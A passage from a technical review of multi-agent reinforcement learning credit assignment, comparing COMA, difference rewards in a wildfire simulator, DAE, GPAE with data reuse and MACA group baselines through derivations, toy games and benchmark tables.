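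It is unknown whether the critics ranked each agent's actions roughly correctly, because the measured credit at the original moments was about as large as its sampling error. For two of the four critics, it was smaller. Moghaddasi used 256 replays per action for one critic but still did not reach the precision set in advance.

### Why predicting returns is not enough

R² depends almost entirely on things irrelevant to an agent's credit, which is a small difference between large values. One of the audited critics had an R² of 0.954 and a typical error of 0.0117 in predicting the return, while the typical measured credit was 0.00014, about 80 times smaller than the error. These figures imply that the returns had a standard deviation of about 0.055. A critic that perfectly predicted the average return in every situation but gave all of an agent's actions the same value would therefore have an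 R² above 0.9999 while giving no credit.

A second problem is that each sample shows the return for only one action, so the critic must estimate the values of the other 19 from other situations. Moghaddasi shows that the data may not determine these values. If $\lambda$ is added to any critic's value for an action $b$ that the agent never took in this situation with these teammates' actions, the fit to the data stays the same, but the credit for the action taken changes by $-p_b\lambda$, where $p_b$ is the probability of $b$ under the agent's policy. If $p_b$ is 5% and $\lambda$ is 0.0117, the credit shifts by 0.0006, four times the typical measured credit.

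The argument assumes that the critic can assign any value to any input, but a neural network can't, because it shares weights between similar inputs. This sharing often helps, but it also lets the network's design determine the credit where the data don't. The almost identical rankings before and after training look like an example. Eight agents with 20 actions each have 25.6 billion joint actions, so most of the comparisons will always rely on generalisation.

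As in the idle-partner game, such an error biases learning only when the agent takes the poorly estimated action. If the critic overvalues a rare action, the agent gets a positive advantage each time it tries that action, until enough returns correct the critic. A remedy is to keep the sampled return for the chosen action and use the critic only for the baseline, but none of FLARE's learned-credit runs did this.

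An inaccurate critic can still be useful when some actions are much better than others. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) proves for a single agent that a critic ranks two actions correctly on average if their true success probabilities differ by more than a threshold that depends on the critic's error. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), also about a single agent, the critic ordered only 57% of pairs of actions correctly. It ordered 53% correctly in the half of the pairs whose critic values were closest, and 71% in the quarter whose values were furthest apart. Choosing among four candidate actions by the critic's value of the resulting state still raised the success rate from 57% to 70%. A single agent's action rarely makes that much difference in a large team, so this kind of critic may help less there.

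### The same signal, exact and learned

FLARE's difference reward and its learned credit differ in more than accuracy, because the difference reward covers the immediate effect of an action and the learned credit covers all of its later effects. Castellini and colleagues ran a narrower comparison that changed only the source of the counterfactual rewards. The same policy gradient method used difference rewards either from the true reward function or from a network trained to predict the reward.

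The comparison used two tasks on a 10 × 10 grid. In the first, agents must spread out over landmarks without colliding. The exact version learned good policies at every team size. The learned version did as well with three agents but fell behind in larger teams. In the second task, agents must keep a randomly moving prey in sight, and the learned version stayed equal or close to the exact one at every team size.

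The networks' accuracy matches this pattern. Castellini and colleagues measured the errors on situations that the trained policies reach and on situations drawn uniformly from the whole task. On the prey task, the reward network's errors stayed low on both. On the landmark task, its errors on the uniformly drawn situations grew with the number of agents. Counterfactual rewards depend on actions that the agents seldom take, so one would expect these errors to matter. This is the best evidence here that counterfactual credit works and that the failures come from errors in the learned estimates, although the tasks are small.

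Castellini and colleagues also tested COMA's critic by comparing its values with the average return over 100 replays from the same situation and action. The critic's errors were generally larger than the reward network's, relative to the range of values each had to predict. On the landmark task, the critic's errors grew with the number of agents, even in situations the policies often reached. This difference between the networks is to be expected, because a critic learns long-run values that change whenever any agent's policy changes, and its training targets usually include its own earlier estimates. A reward network learns to predict a number that the environment supplies directly, and the right answer for a given input never changes.

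However, on the prey task with more agents, COMA did badly even though its critic had a very low error. With five or eight agents, it did worse than both independent learners and a method with the same kind of critic but no counterfactual baseline. Castellini and colleagues think the critic had fitted the values of a poor policy and kept the agents at that policy. FLARE's audit suggests another possibility, that the values were accurate but the small differences between them were not. Castellini and colleagues did not measure the credit itself, so their experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

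They suggest that COMA suffers more from a bad critic because it uses more of the critic's estimates. But the extra estimates enter only the baseline, where they can add noise without adding bias. Tuning may also have played a part, since they chose the learning rates with three agents and kept them for larger teams. On the landmark task, COMA's policy learning rate was a tenth of the other methods' rate.

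### Other explanations for COMA's results

*Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes COMA's difficulties to variance, because each agent's credit still depends on the actions its teammates happened to take. The paper proposes giving each agent a local critic that averages over its teammates' behaviour.

A small game from Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shows how much noise is left. One agent chooses cereal or pickles and the other chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If both agents choose at random, the advantages for cereal are:

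| Signal | Partner chooses milk | Partner chooses vodka | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared advantage | +2 | −1 | +0.5 | 2.25 |
| Counterfactual advantage | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| Exact local critic | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

COMA's credit is noisier than a perfect local critic's but less noisy than the shared advantage. The remaining noise from teammates may therefore explain why COMA performs worse than a method with good local critics, but not why it would perform worse than a method with a shared signal.

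Some noise comes from what the teammates observe. In another game from Lyu and colleagues, each of two agents observes a random bit and must guess the other's. The team gets 10 if both are right, −10 if both are wrong, and 0 otherwise. No policy can do better than chance, and an exact local critic gives every guess a value of 0. A centralised critic conditions on both bits, so its values have a variance of 50. The counterfactual baseline removes the partner's share and leaves ±5, a variance of 25 that comes entirely from the partner's bit, which the agent can't observe.

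Exact local and centralised critics give the same expected gradient, but the local critic gives less noisy policy updates, so in theory it is better. In practice it is often harder to learn, because it has to average over everything the teammates might see and do. Lyu and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between noise in the policy updates and errors in the critic. In their experiments, local and centralised critics that used the agents' histories performed about equally on most tasks. The centralised critics were less stable on a few, and on a task where agents must catch a moving target together, they fell behind when the grid grew from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12.

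Bias from the critic's inputs is a third candidate. COMA's usual critic takes the state as input, but not the agents' histories. Lyu and colleagues prove that such a critic can give the wrong gradient even when its values are exact. In one of their examples, two agents must open one of two doors, and a tiger waits behind the other. Listening gives a reward of −2 and reveals the correct side 85% of the time. If both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, the team can be almost certain that opening the right-hand door will give a reward of 20. Listening once more then has a value of about 18. But the state contains only the tiger's location, and a state-based critic averages over everything the agents might have heard, so it assigns listening a value of −18.2 for every history.

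The bias is real, but it doesn't explain COMA's results on SMAC. Lyu and colleagues tested COMA with different critics on SMAC, and the state-based critic did best in most scenarios, probably because units there rarely need to remember much. The bias is also unlikely to explain the FLARE results, because the agents act only on their current observation and the audited critics received almost the whole state.

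One-step training targets could contribute to the critic's problems, but they can't be the main cause in FLARE. A one-step target adds the next reward to the critic's own estimate of what follows, so errors spread from one estimate to the next. COMA doesn't require such targets. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, describe its critic as learning with TD(λ), which mixes targets of different lengths much as GAE does. Moghaddasi tried twelve critic settings with three seeds each, including λ = 1, which uses the full observed return, and none beat the shared reward.

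Even with better targets, COMA still relies on the critic's value for the chosen action. This may be its main weakness, since COMA improved considerably on SMAC when Li and colleagues replaced that value.

The critic's architecture also introduces error. The critic takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs a value for each action of the remaining agent. *Semi-On-Policy Training for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) points out that the same joint action can then have a different value depending on which agent the critic is evaluating. The paper fixes this by feeding the whole joint action to the critic, which multiplies the computation by roughly the number of actions each agent has.

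A more informative training signal may help more than a different architecture. *Policy Gradient With Value Function Approximation For Collective Multiagent Planning* (2018) found that a critic trained only to match the global return worked badly on larger problems, and that training its parts on the agents' individual values made learning much faster. Training on individual values requires a reward that divides naturally among the agents, unlike a win or loss in battle.

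### One step or the whole episode

FLARE's difference reward may succeed as much because of its short horizon as because it is exact. With the randomness held fixed, the immediate effect of an agent's suppression has almost no noise. The effect over the rest of the episode is much harder to measure, even with a perfect simulator, because one small change can alter how the fire spreads. Sixteen replays per action were not enough to separate that effect from noise. An exact counterfactual advantage over the whole episode could therefore be a poor training signal in this task unless the simulator ran very many replays.

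Because of the short horizon, a crew that builds a fireline ahead of the fire gets no difference reward for it, then or later, since the line saves nothing in the step when the crew builds it. The gate example has the same weakness. On one test fire that Moghaddasi chose in advance, the ground crews that had learned from the difference reward mostly wet burning cells directly. Under an earlier version of the rules, a hand-written strategy that used only firelines and aircraft drops beat them in two of five scenarios, one with three separate fires and one with more aircraft. The hand-written strategy could see the whole map, though, so its advantage may have come from better information.

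FLARE is also a single simulator, and the method needs one extra simulated step for each agent that treats a cell. Many simulators can't restore a saved moment exactly, and physical robots can't either. COMA avoids this requirement, but *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), which introduced it, already predicted that centralised critics would be harder to train with many agents.

Two further experiments in FLARE would help separate the effect of exactness from that of horizon. Moghaddasi proposes computing the difference reward over several steps, which would give crews credit for firelines. If performance improved and then declined as the number of steps grew, noise from later events would be the likely reason for the decline. The other experiment would train a network to predict the one-step reward and use it for the counterfactual, as Castellini and colleagues did. If this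 learned version performed as well as the exact difference reward, the long horizon would explain why learned credit failed, and agents could get most of the benefit without replay.

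## Agent-specific advantages over several steps

COMA's credit is meant to include every later consequence of an action, but the policy learns about those consequences only through the critic. Suppose a unit makes a good move and the team wins the battle 20 steps later. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, GAE passes 29% of the winning reward back to that move, even if the value network has learned nothing. COMA passes none of it back until the critic has learned how much better that move was than the unit's other options.

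For this reason Li and colleagues call COMA's advantage a high-bias estimator. Even after they replaced the critic's value for the chosen action with sampled rewards, COMA did much worse than their own method, difference advantage estimation (DAE). DAE and the newer generalised per-agent advantage estimation (GPAE) both give each agent its own baseline and keep GAE's sum over many steps.

### From difference rewards to DAE

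DAE starts from potential-based reward shaping, a technique from single-agent learning. This technique adds $\gamma\phi_{t+1} - \phi_t$ to the reward at every step, where $\phi$ is a chosen function called the potential. In the discounted sum, the potential added at one step cancels the potential subtracted at the next, so only the first $-\phi_t$ remains.

Li and colleagues use the team reward averaged over agent $i$'s own action as the potential:

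$$\phi_{i,t} = \mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \pi_i}\big[r(s_t, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i,t})\big].$$

The shaped return is then $G_t - \phi_{i,t}$. Since $\phi_{i,t}$ doesn't depend on the action agent $i$ took, it is a valid baseline, so subtracting it doesn't change the expected gradient.

This removes the teammates' influence on the current reward, but not on later ones, which cause most of the noise in a long task. Li and colleagues therefore shape the shaped reward again, and repeat. After $k$ rounds the return is

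$$G_t - \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} \gamma^l \phi_{i,t+l}.$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches the discounted sum of difference rewards, with the agent's average behaviour as the default. To get something in between, they average over all $k$ with weights $(1-\beta)\beta^k$, where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. The algebra reduces to subtracting $\beta^{l+1}\phi_{i,t+l}$ from the reward $l$ steps ahead. Putting these rewards into GAE's one-step errors gives DAE:

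$$\hat{A}^{\text{DAE}}_{i,t} = \sum_{l\ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \big( r_{t+l} - \beta^{l+1}\phi_{i,t+l} + \gamma V_{t+l+1} - V_{t+l} \big).$$

DAE is ordinary GAE at $\beta = 0$ and GAE on difference rewards at $\beta = 1$. The reward function is usually unknown, so it trains a second network to predict the reward for each of an agent's actions.

### The bias in summed difference rewards

Only the first round of shaping is guaranteed to preserve the gradient. The second round should average the once-shaped reward over agent $i$'s current action. That reward contains $\phi_{i,t+1}$, which depends on the next state and therefore on the current action, but Li and colleagues use its sampled value instead of averaging it. If they averaged it too, the gradient would stay correct, and infinitely many rounds would subtract exactly COMA's baseline from the return. Averaging $\phi_{i,t+1}$ would require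 knowing which state each alternative action leads to.

The resulting bias is severe at $\beta = 1$. In any later state, the average over the agent's own actions equals its expected reward there, so the reward minus this average has a mean of zero and drops out of the expected gradient. At $\lambda = 1$, where the values $V$ cancel, only the effect on the immediate reward is left, so in expectation the agent learns to ignore later rewards.

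For other values of $\beta$, a reward $l \ge 1$ steps ahead keeps a share $1 - \beta^{l+1}$ of its proper weight in the expected gradient. The immediate reward always keeps its full weight. At $\lambda = 1$ the shares are:

| $\beta$ | Next step | 10 steps ahead | 50 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
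| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $\lambda$ below 1, the shares also depend on how the algorithm trains $V$.

Suppose the agent in the gate example could earn the team a reward of 1 immediately instead of opening the gate. With no discounting and $\beta = 0.95$, the teammate's reward of 10 at the next step counts as only 0.975, so the agent learns to take the 1. The distortion is strongest for rewards that arrive soon after the action, whereas ordinary discounting reduces later rewards the most.

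In their proof that summed difference rewards leave the gradient unaffected, Castellini and colleagues treat the later averages as independent of the agent's current action, which is true only if actions don't affect later states or teammates' later behaviour. The exact version of their method still learned well, perhaps because short-sighted agents can do well in their tasks. In the landmark task, for example, a step toward an uncovered landmark raises the reward almost at once.

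The later terms average to zero only when the baseline is an expectation over the agent's own policy. FLARE's difference reward instead compares the agent's suppression with no suppression, so its later terms still credited agents for moving toward the fire.

Li and colleagues also bound the loss that this bias can cause. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy can have a discounted return above 100, but the bound already exceeds 100 at $\beta = 0.34$. It is therefore of little use for estimating how much harm the bias does in practice.

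### DAE in three kinds of task

Li and colleagues ran DAE with MAPPO's policy update and parameter sharing, using five seeds per setting. Since $\beta = 0$ gives plain GAE, they could compare advantage estimates without changing the rest of the algorithm.

The first task was a game of 16 steps with 16 agents, each with 16 actions. Only one agent's action affects the reward at each step, and it is a different agent each time. Agents learned faster with larger values of $\beta$, and difference rewards performed best. The game favors difference rewards because actions don't affect later steps, which removes the bias, and because the network can predict the reward very easily.

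In three particle tasks, teams of three to five agents had to cover landmarks, form a polygon or spread out along a line. Both $\beta = 0.95$ and $\beta = 1$ generally learned faster than GAE. But by the end of training, $\beta = 1$ usually performed worse than $\beta = 0.95$ and sometimes worse than GAE. This is consistent with better credit assignment helping early on and the bias limiting the final policy.

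The third test used nine SMAC maps. Difference rewards and COMA's advantage were unstable and did poorly on all of them. On the easy and hard maps, $\beta = 0.9$ learned faster than GAE but ended with lower performance. The best $\beta$ was 0.6 on the hard maps and 0.3 on the hardest.

Li and colleagues conclude that $\beta$ should fall as tasks get harder. This could be because errors in the reward network matter more when the reward is hard to predict, because the bias matters more when good play requires giving up some reward now for more later, or both. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but a test with the exact reward function would isolate the bias.

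At $\beta = 0.3$, DAE subtracts 30% of the baseline from the current reward, 9% at the next step and under 3% after that. The best version on the hardest maps is therefore close to GAE with a small correction. On one easy map, the standard deviation of the advantages was similar for every $\beta$, so the correction removed little of the overall variation there. Tuning may also explain part of the gains on SMAC, since Li and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ on the same maps they reported, and plain GAE has no $\beta$ to tune.

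### The per-agent value in GPAE

Kim and colleagues avoid DAE's bias by averaging values instead of rewards. Their per-agent value is

$$\bar{Q}_i(s,\mathbf{a}_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \pi_i}\big[Q(s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big],$$

which is COMA's baseline. Unlike COMA, GPAE trains a network to output the average directly from the state, the teammates' actions and agent $i$'s action probabilities. It never has to estimate values for individual actions that the agent didn't take.

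GPAE then replaces $V$ in GAE with the per-agent value:

$$\delta^i_t = r_t + \gamma \bar{Q}_i(s_{t+1},\mathbf{a}_{-i,t+1}) - \bar{Q}_i(s_t,\mathbf{a}_{-i,t}), \qquad \hat{A}^i_t = \sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta^i_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, each later value appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

$$\hat{A}^i_t = (r_t + \gamma \bar{Q}_{i,t+1} - \bar{Q}_{i,t}) + \gamma(r_{t+1} + \gamma \bar{Q}_{i,t+2} - \bar{Q}_{i,t+1}) + \dots = G_t - \bar{Q}_i(s_t,\mathbf{a}_{-i,t}).$$

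With $\lambda = 1$, the later subtractions in GPAE cancel, leaving the sampled return minus a baseline that doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action. The expected gradient is therefore correct even if the network's values are wrong. DAE is biased because its later subtractions don't cancel. With $\lambda$ below 1, errors in the values of later states can bias GPAE's gradient, as they can with GAE.

The network learns from the same errors. Kim and colleagues prove that, when the averages are exact, each update multiplies the largest error in $\bar{Q}_i$ by at most $\gamma$, so the estimates converge. The proof assumes that the agents observe the full state.

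If the effects of an action are easy to simulate, one can build a similar baseline without a neural network that takes the teammates' actions as input. *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (2025) generates the next state for each of an agent's possible actions, scores these states with an ordinary centralised critic and averages the scores, weighted by the agent's policy. Each action in a networked system has only a local effect, so constructing an alternative state takes the same amount of work however large the system is. The paper defines the advantage with one-step returns but uses GAE returns in its implementation.

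### Where the teammates' noise goes

GPAE removes less of the teammates' noise than its baseline suggests. In the repeated sum-of-choices game, where agents pick +1 or −1, the exact per-agent value at even odds is the sum of the teammates' current choices, since all future choices average to zero. GPAE's one-step error is therefore

$$\delta^i_t = a_{i,t} + \gamma \sum_{j\ne i} a_{j,t+1}.$$

The teammates' current actions drop out, but their next actions enter through $\bar{Q}_i(s_{t+1},\mathbf{a}_{-i,t+1})$. Over the whole sum, the variance from the teammates is multiplied by $\gamma^2$ for any $\lambda$, a reduction of only about 2% at $\gamma = 0.99$.

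For sixteen agents with $\lambda = 0.95$, GPAE removes about 2% of the total variance, while subtracting the counterfactual baseline once from an ordinary GAE estimate removes 11%. This alternative, which uses $V$ for all the later values, would be a useful comparison. The game is only one case, and GPAE should do better where the current actions matter much more than the next ones. But it gives a reason to expect modest gains from GPAE when the values are accurate and the data is fresh.

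### Learning from old data

Unlike MAPPO, GPAE can keep recent batches in a short buffer and use them again, which requires correcting for how much the policies have changed. For old data, Kim and colleagues replace the factor $\lambda$ at each step with a weight $c^i_t$:

$$\hat{A}^i_t = \sum_{l\ge t} \gamma^{l-t}\Big(\prod_{j=t+1}^{l} c^i_j\Big)\,\delta^i_l.$$

If the current policies would rarely choose the actions taken at some step, that step's weight is small, so everything after it counts for less and the estimate relies more on the network.

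The exact correction uses the joint importance ratio, the product of all the agents' ratios, which can become very large or very small. V-trace, a single-agent method, caps such ratios at 1. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues, 2021) had already applied V-trace to teams using the joint ratio when Kim and colleagues wrote that nobody had explored such techniques in multi-agent systems. It includes a convergence proof and tests on 14 SMAC maps.

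Kim and colleagues compare three weights, where $\rho_i$ is the agent's own ratio and $\rho_{-i}$ the product of its teammates' ratios:

- Joint truncation uses $\lambda\min(1, \rho_i\rho_{-i})$, which is the same for every agent.
- Individual truncation uses $\lambda\min(1, \rho_i)$ and ignores the teammates.
- Double truncation uses $\lambda\min\big(1, \rho_i\min(\eta, \rho_{-i})\big)$, with $\eta$ usually 1.05.

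The following example has five agents and leaves out the factor $\lambda$.

| Agent's own ratio | Ratio of each teammate | Joint | Individual | Double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.41 |

In the first row, the agent has become less likely to take its old action, but small increases in four teammates' ratios offset this in the joint ratio. Double truncation prevents this by limiting the teammates' product to 1.05. In the second row, the teammates have become less likely to take their old actions. Individual truncation does not account for this, while double truncation gives the same weight as the joint ratio.

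Double truncation never gives a larger weight than joint truncation, so its weights also shrink quickly in big teams. If ten agents each have a ratio of 0.9, the weight is at most 0.35 for one step and 0.12 for two. The estimate then depends mostly on the network's values, much like a one-step method. Kim and colleagues' largest team had ten agents, so it is unclear how well double truncation works with more.

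They also centre PPO's clipping range on the current policy, rather than on the policy that collected the data, so that clipping limits the change made in the current round. With an old batch, the policy may already be outside the usual range, and clipping would block many updates from the start.

Truncation biases the estimate. Kim and colleagues prove that GPAE keeps the correct gradient with the full joint ratio. For the truncated weights they use, they show only that the bias is finite, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ one part of their bound is about 300 times the largest possible return. A value network trained on old batches also partly reflects how the teammates used to behave, though this should matter little if the buffer is short and the policies change slowly.

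### Results on SMAX and MABrax

Kim and colleagues trained each method for 10 million environment steps with five seeds. The SMAX figures are percentage win rates, and the last three rows are returns on MABrax robots.

| Task | MAPPO | DAE | COMA | GPAE, on-policy | GPAE, with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 3.1 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 93.7 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2.6 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 87.3 |
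| 10m_vs_11m | 36.4 | 25.0 | 1.3 | 47.5 | 98.5 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 99.0 | 98.9 | 80.4 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| smacv2_5_units | 75.2 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| smacv2_10_units | 63.5 | 65.7 | 47.4 | 69.0 | 75.0 |
| ant-4x2 | 1,379 | 1,441 | 950 | 1,666 | 3,574 |
| halfcheetah-6x1 | 2,965 | 2,983 | 2,017 | 3,138 | 3,463 |
| walker2d-6x1 | 489 | 591 | 242 | 697 | 912 |

On-policy GPAE beat MAPPO on all six SMAX tasks and all six MABrax tasks, but the gains were modest, averaging about 5 percentage points on SMAX and ranging from 6% to 43% on MABrax. Reuse added another 37 points on average on SMAX, nearly all of it on three maps. On the two tasks modelled on SMACv2, where starting positions vary, reuse added only 1 and 6 points. On ant-4x2, reuse more than doubled the return.

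COMA and on-policy GPAE use the same baseline in principle, but GPAE's average SMAX win rate was 21 points higher. Using sampled rewards over several steps therefore seems to have mattered more than assigning credit to individual agents, which added 5 points over MAPPO. The comparison is imperfect because COMA and GPAE train different networks.

DAE did about as well as MAPPO. Kim and colleagues wrote their own implementation and fixed $\beta$ at 0.5 for every task, although Li and colleagues had found that the best value varied from 0.3 to 1. These results therefore don't show how well a tuned DAE would do.

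MAPPO scored only 3.1% on 5m_vs_6m in SMAX, but it reached 89% on the map of the same name in SMAC, a different simulator. Kim and colleagues collected 16,384 steps per batch in SMAX, so 10 million steps gave MAPPO only about 610 batches. It learned slowly within this budget and might do much better in a longer run.

### How much of the gain is credit?

Comparing 3.1% with 93.7% mixes two changes, a different advantage and more use of each batch. Kim and colleagues' appendix separates them on 5m_vs_6m by giving GAE and DAE the same reuse as GPAE. These are win rates in per cent:

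| Use of data | GAE | DAE | GPAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 3.1 | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| Reuse without correction | 10.6 | 10.8 | 34.5 |
| Reuse, joint truncation | 10.9 | 9.7 | 44.4 |
| Reuse, individual truncation | 9.6 | 14.5 | 58.6 |
| Reuse, double truncation | 35.1 | 29.4 | 93.7 |

GPAE's 93.7% should therefore be compared with the 35.1% that MAPPO reached with equal reuse. Reuse alone added 32 points to MAPPO, and the per-agent value alone added about 6. The remaining 53 points of the gap between GPAE and MAPPO without reuse appeared only when GPAE had both.

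One possible explanation is that old data contains actions chosen by old versions of the teammates. $V(s)$ doesn't depend on those actions, so it can be a poor baseline for what happened. The per-agent value takes the teammates' actions as input, so its baseline fits the step regardless of which policies chose those actions. If this explanation is right, agent-specific values help more with old data than the on-policy results suggest.

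However, the 35.1% arm doesn't strictly use a shared advantage. Double truncation gives each agent its own weights, so even GAE produces different advantages for different agents. With joint truncation, which gives every agent the same weights, GPAE's lead was 34 points instead of 59, and without any correction it was 24. The per-agent value clearly helped on this map in every version with reuse, but how much it helped depended heavily on the correction.

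This evidence comes from one map, which Kim and colleagues picked for their ablations because it had one of the largest gaps between methods. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, GPAE rose from 6.1% to 74.9% with reuse and no correction, then to 87.3% with double truncation. They did not test GAE with reuse there or on the other ten tasks, so GPAE's lead on ant-4x2, for example, could be mostly due to reuse.

The result also seems fragile on 5m_vs_6m, where GPAE won 93.1% of battles with $\eta = 1.1$ but 39.4% with $\eta = 1.15$. Kim and colleagues' figures support their description of the method as robust between 1.0 and 1.05, but the sudden drop just above that range needs an explanation. Neither Kim's nor Li's team tested whether shuffling the advantages among the agents would give part of the same gain, as the earlier experiments with random noise suggest it might.

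### Why a larger gap doesn't prove better credit

In the three-unit battle with an idle unit, Kim and colleagues treat a larger gap between the other units' average advantage and the idle unit's as better credit. Kim and colleagues' published figure gives these values:

| Advantage estimator | Gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GAE | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| DAE | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| COMA | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| GPAE, on-policy | 0.05 | 0.60 |
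| GPAE, with reuse | 0.13 | 0.63 |

COMA has a larger gap than DAE and GAE but the lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its one-step estimates. If they are right, the gap alone doesn't predict how well agents learn.

A gap is accurate if it matches how much the stop actually hurt the team. Doubling every advantage also doubles the gap but adds no information, and PPO's normalisation then removes the difference. The FLARE critics, which greatly exaggerated each agent's credit, would have scored very well if judged by the size of the gap. Sometimes the correct gap is zero, for example when the idle unit had no enemy in range and no reason to move.

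The longer version of the paper estimates the true loss from stopping at about 0.063, with about 0.011 from lower damage reward and about 0.052 from a lower chance of winning. It reports a measured gap of 0.013 for GPAE with reuse, whereas the figure shows 0.13. GPAE underestimates the loss by a factor of about five if 0.013 is correct, or overestimates it by a factor of about two if 0.13 is correct.

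The estimate of 0.063 is probably too high as well, because it attributes the whole drop in the win rate to one stop. If the unit stops with a probability of 5% at every step, it stops 1.5 times on average in a typical 30-step battle, and each stop lowers the win rate by about 0.045.

Kim and colleagues also found that the gap was close to zero in battles without a forced stop. This rules out a constant difference between the agents, but the credit could still be the wrong size. The gap also doesn't measure noise that all agents share. In the repeated sum-of-choices game, GPAE's average gap between two agents is exactly right even though each agent's update is almost as noisy as under GAE, because most of the noise is the same for both agents and cancels when one subtracts their advantages.

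A direct test would be to replay the battle twice from the same moment, once with the stop and once with the action the policy would have chosen. Repeating this across many situations, including those where stopping did no harm, would show whether the estimated credit matches the measured difference in outcome.

### Counting the cost

Measured in environment steps, GPAE with reuse is far more sample-efficient on several tasks, but it also trains on each step more times. On-policy training made five passes over each batch. With four batches in the buffer and five passes per round, each batch would get about 20 passes. MAPPO can't make 20 passes over each new batch without a loss in performance, because Yu and colleagues found that many passes hurt it. Kim and colleagues didn't test smaller, more frequent batches, which would be another way to get more updates from 10 million steps.

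The estimators also need different networks. GPAE replaces the value network with one that also takes the teammates' actions as input, and Kim and colleagues halved the width of the input layers to keep the total size similar. DAE keeps the value network and adds a recurrent reward network. Because this network is recurrent, it can predict rewards that depend on earlier events, such as the bonus for winning a battle. In Li and colleagues' experiments, its hidden layers were twice as wide as those of the policy and value networks.

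Kim and colleagues report that GPAE increased training time by at most 6% over GAE. They don't specify whether this includes data reuse, which could take considerably longer if it multiplies the number of gradient steps. SMAX runs quickly on graphics processors, and with a simulator that fast, running MAPPO for more steps may take less time than reusing data. A comparison at equal training time would be more informative there. On physical robots or slow simulators, environment steps take up most of the training time, so reuse is much more useful.

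Zawalski and colleagues used importance ratios to save time rather than environment steps. Many workers collected data in parallel, so the policies that played the battles lagged slightly behind the one being trained. With 30 workers, training was unstable unless the ratios corrected for this lag. With the correction, training speed increased almost in proportion to the number of workers, and the method won more than 90% of battles on 10 of the 14 SMAC maps. It had no agent-specific baseline and used joint truncation, which with GAE reached only 10.9% in Kim and colleagues' reuse test. The two studies used different simulators and training lengths, but shared credit may be good enough when the data is only slightly out of date.

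## Credit for groups of agents and factored critics

MAPPO's baseline averages over the whole team's actions, and COMA's averages over one agent's actions. Zhao and Xie treat both as special cases of a baseline that averages over the actions of any group containing that agent.

### Baselines for any group

Let $G$ be a group that includes agent $i$. Its baseline is

$$b_G(s,\mathbf{a}_{-G}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_G}\big[Q(s,\mathbf{a}_G,\mathbf{a}_{-G})\big],$$

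where the members of $G$ follow their policies and everyone else's actions stay fixed. If $G$ is the whole team, this is $V(s)$. If $G$ contains only agent $i$, it is COMA's baseline. Every $b_G$ averages over agent $i$'s own action, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided that the choice of group doesn't depend on the action agent $i$ took.

Suppose the team gets 1 if A, B and C all lift the fridge, plus 1 if D sweeps the floor, and each agent does its part with probability ½. With exact values, A's advantage when A lifts is:

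| What happens | Whole team | A, B and C | A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three lift, D sweeps | +1.375 | +0.875 | +0.5 |
| All three lift, D idles | +0.375 | +0.875 | +0.5 |
| C fails to lift, D sweeps | +0.375 | −0.125 | 0 |
| C fails to lift, D idles | −0.625 | −0.125 | 0 |

The team baseline leaves the effect of D's sweeping in A's signal, while the group's baseline and A's own remove it. With log-odds weights, the variance of A's update is 0.086 with the team baseline, 0.023 with the group's and 0.012 with A's own.

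With an exact critic, making the group smaller never raises the variance of the advantage, because that variance comes only from the actions the baseline averages over. The variance of the gradient can still rise, as it did in the "either suffices" game. The case for middle-sized groups therefore depends on learned critics. COMA's baseline requires a critic that captures how every teammate's current action changes the value, whereas a group baseline requires this only for agents outside the group.

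### MACA: mixing three baselines

Zhao and Xie are motivated instead by the fact that an agent can take part in tasks of different group sizes at once. For example, an agent that wears a backpack while helping two others carry a fridge takes part in a one-agent task and a three-agent task. Their method, multi-level advantage credit assignment (MACA), therefore covers several group sizes by using a weighted average of three baselines: one for the whole team, one for the agent alone, and one for a group of teammates closely related to the agent.

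A transformer encoder, a network that relates the items in a sequence to each other, takes all the agents' observations as input. For each agent, the attention weights measure how much the encoder's representation of that agent draws on each teammate's observation. Teammates whose weight exceeds a threshold join the agent's group. The encoder doesn't receive the agents' actions, so the grouping can't depend on them.

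The three baseline weights also vary with the state. MACA trains them with CMA-ES, a search method that tries random variations of the parameters and moves toward the better ones. MACA scores each variation by how much the team's reward rises after a policy update. Ordinary gradient descent can't train the weights because the policy update treats the advantage as a fixed number.

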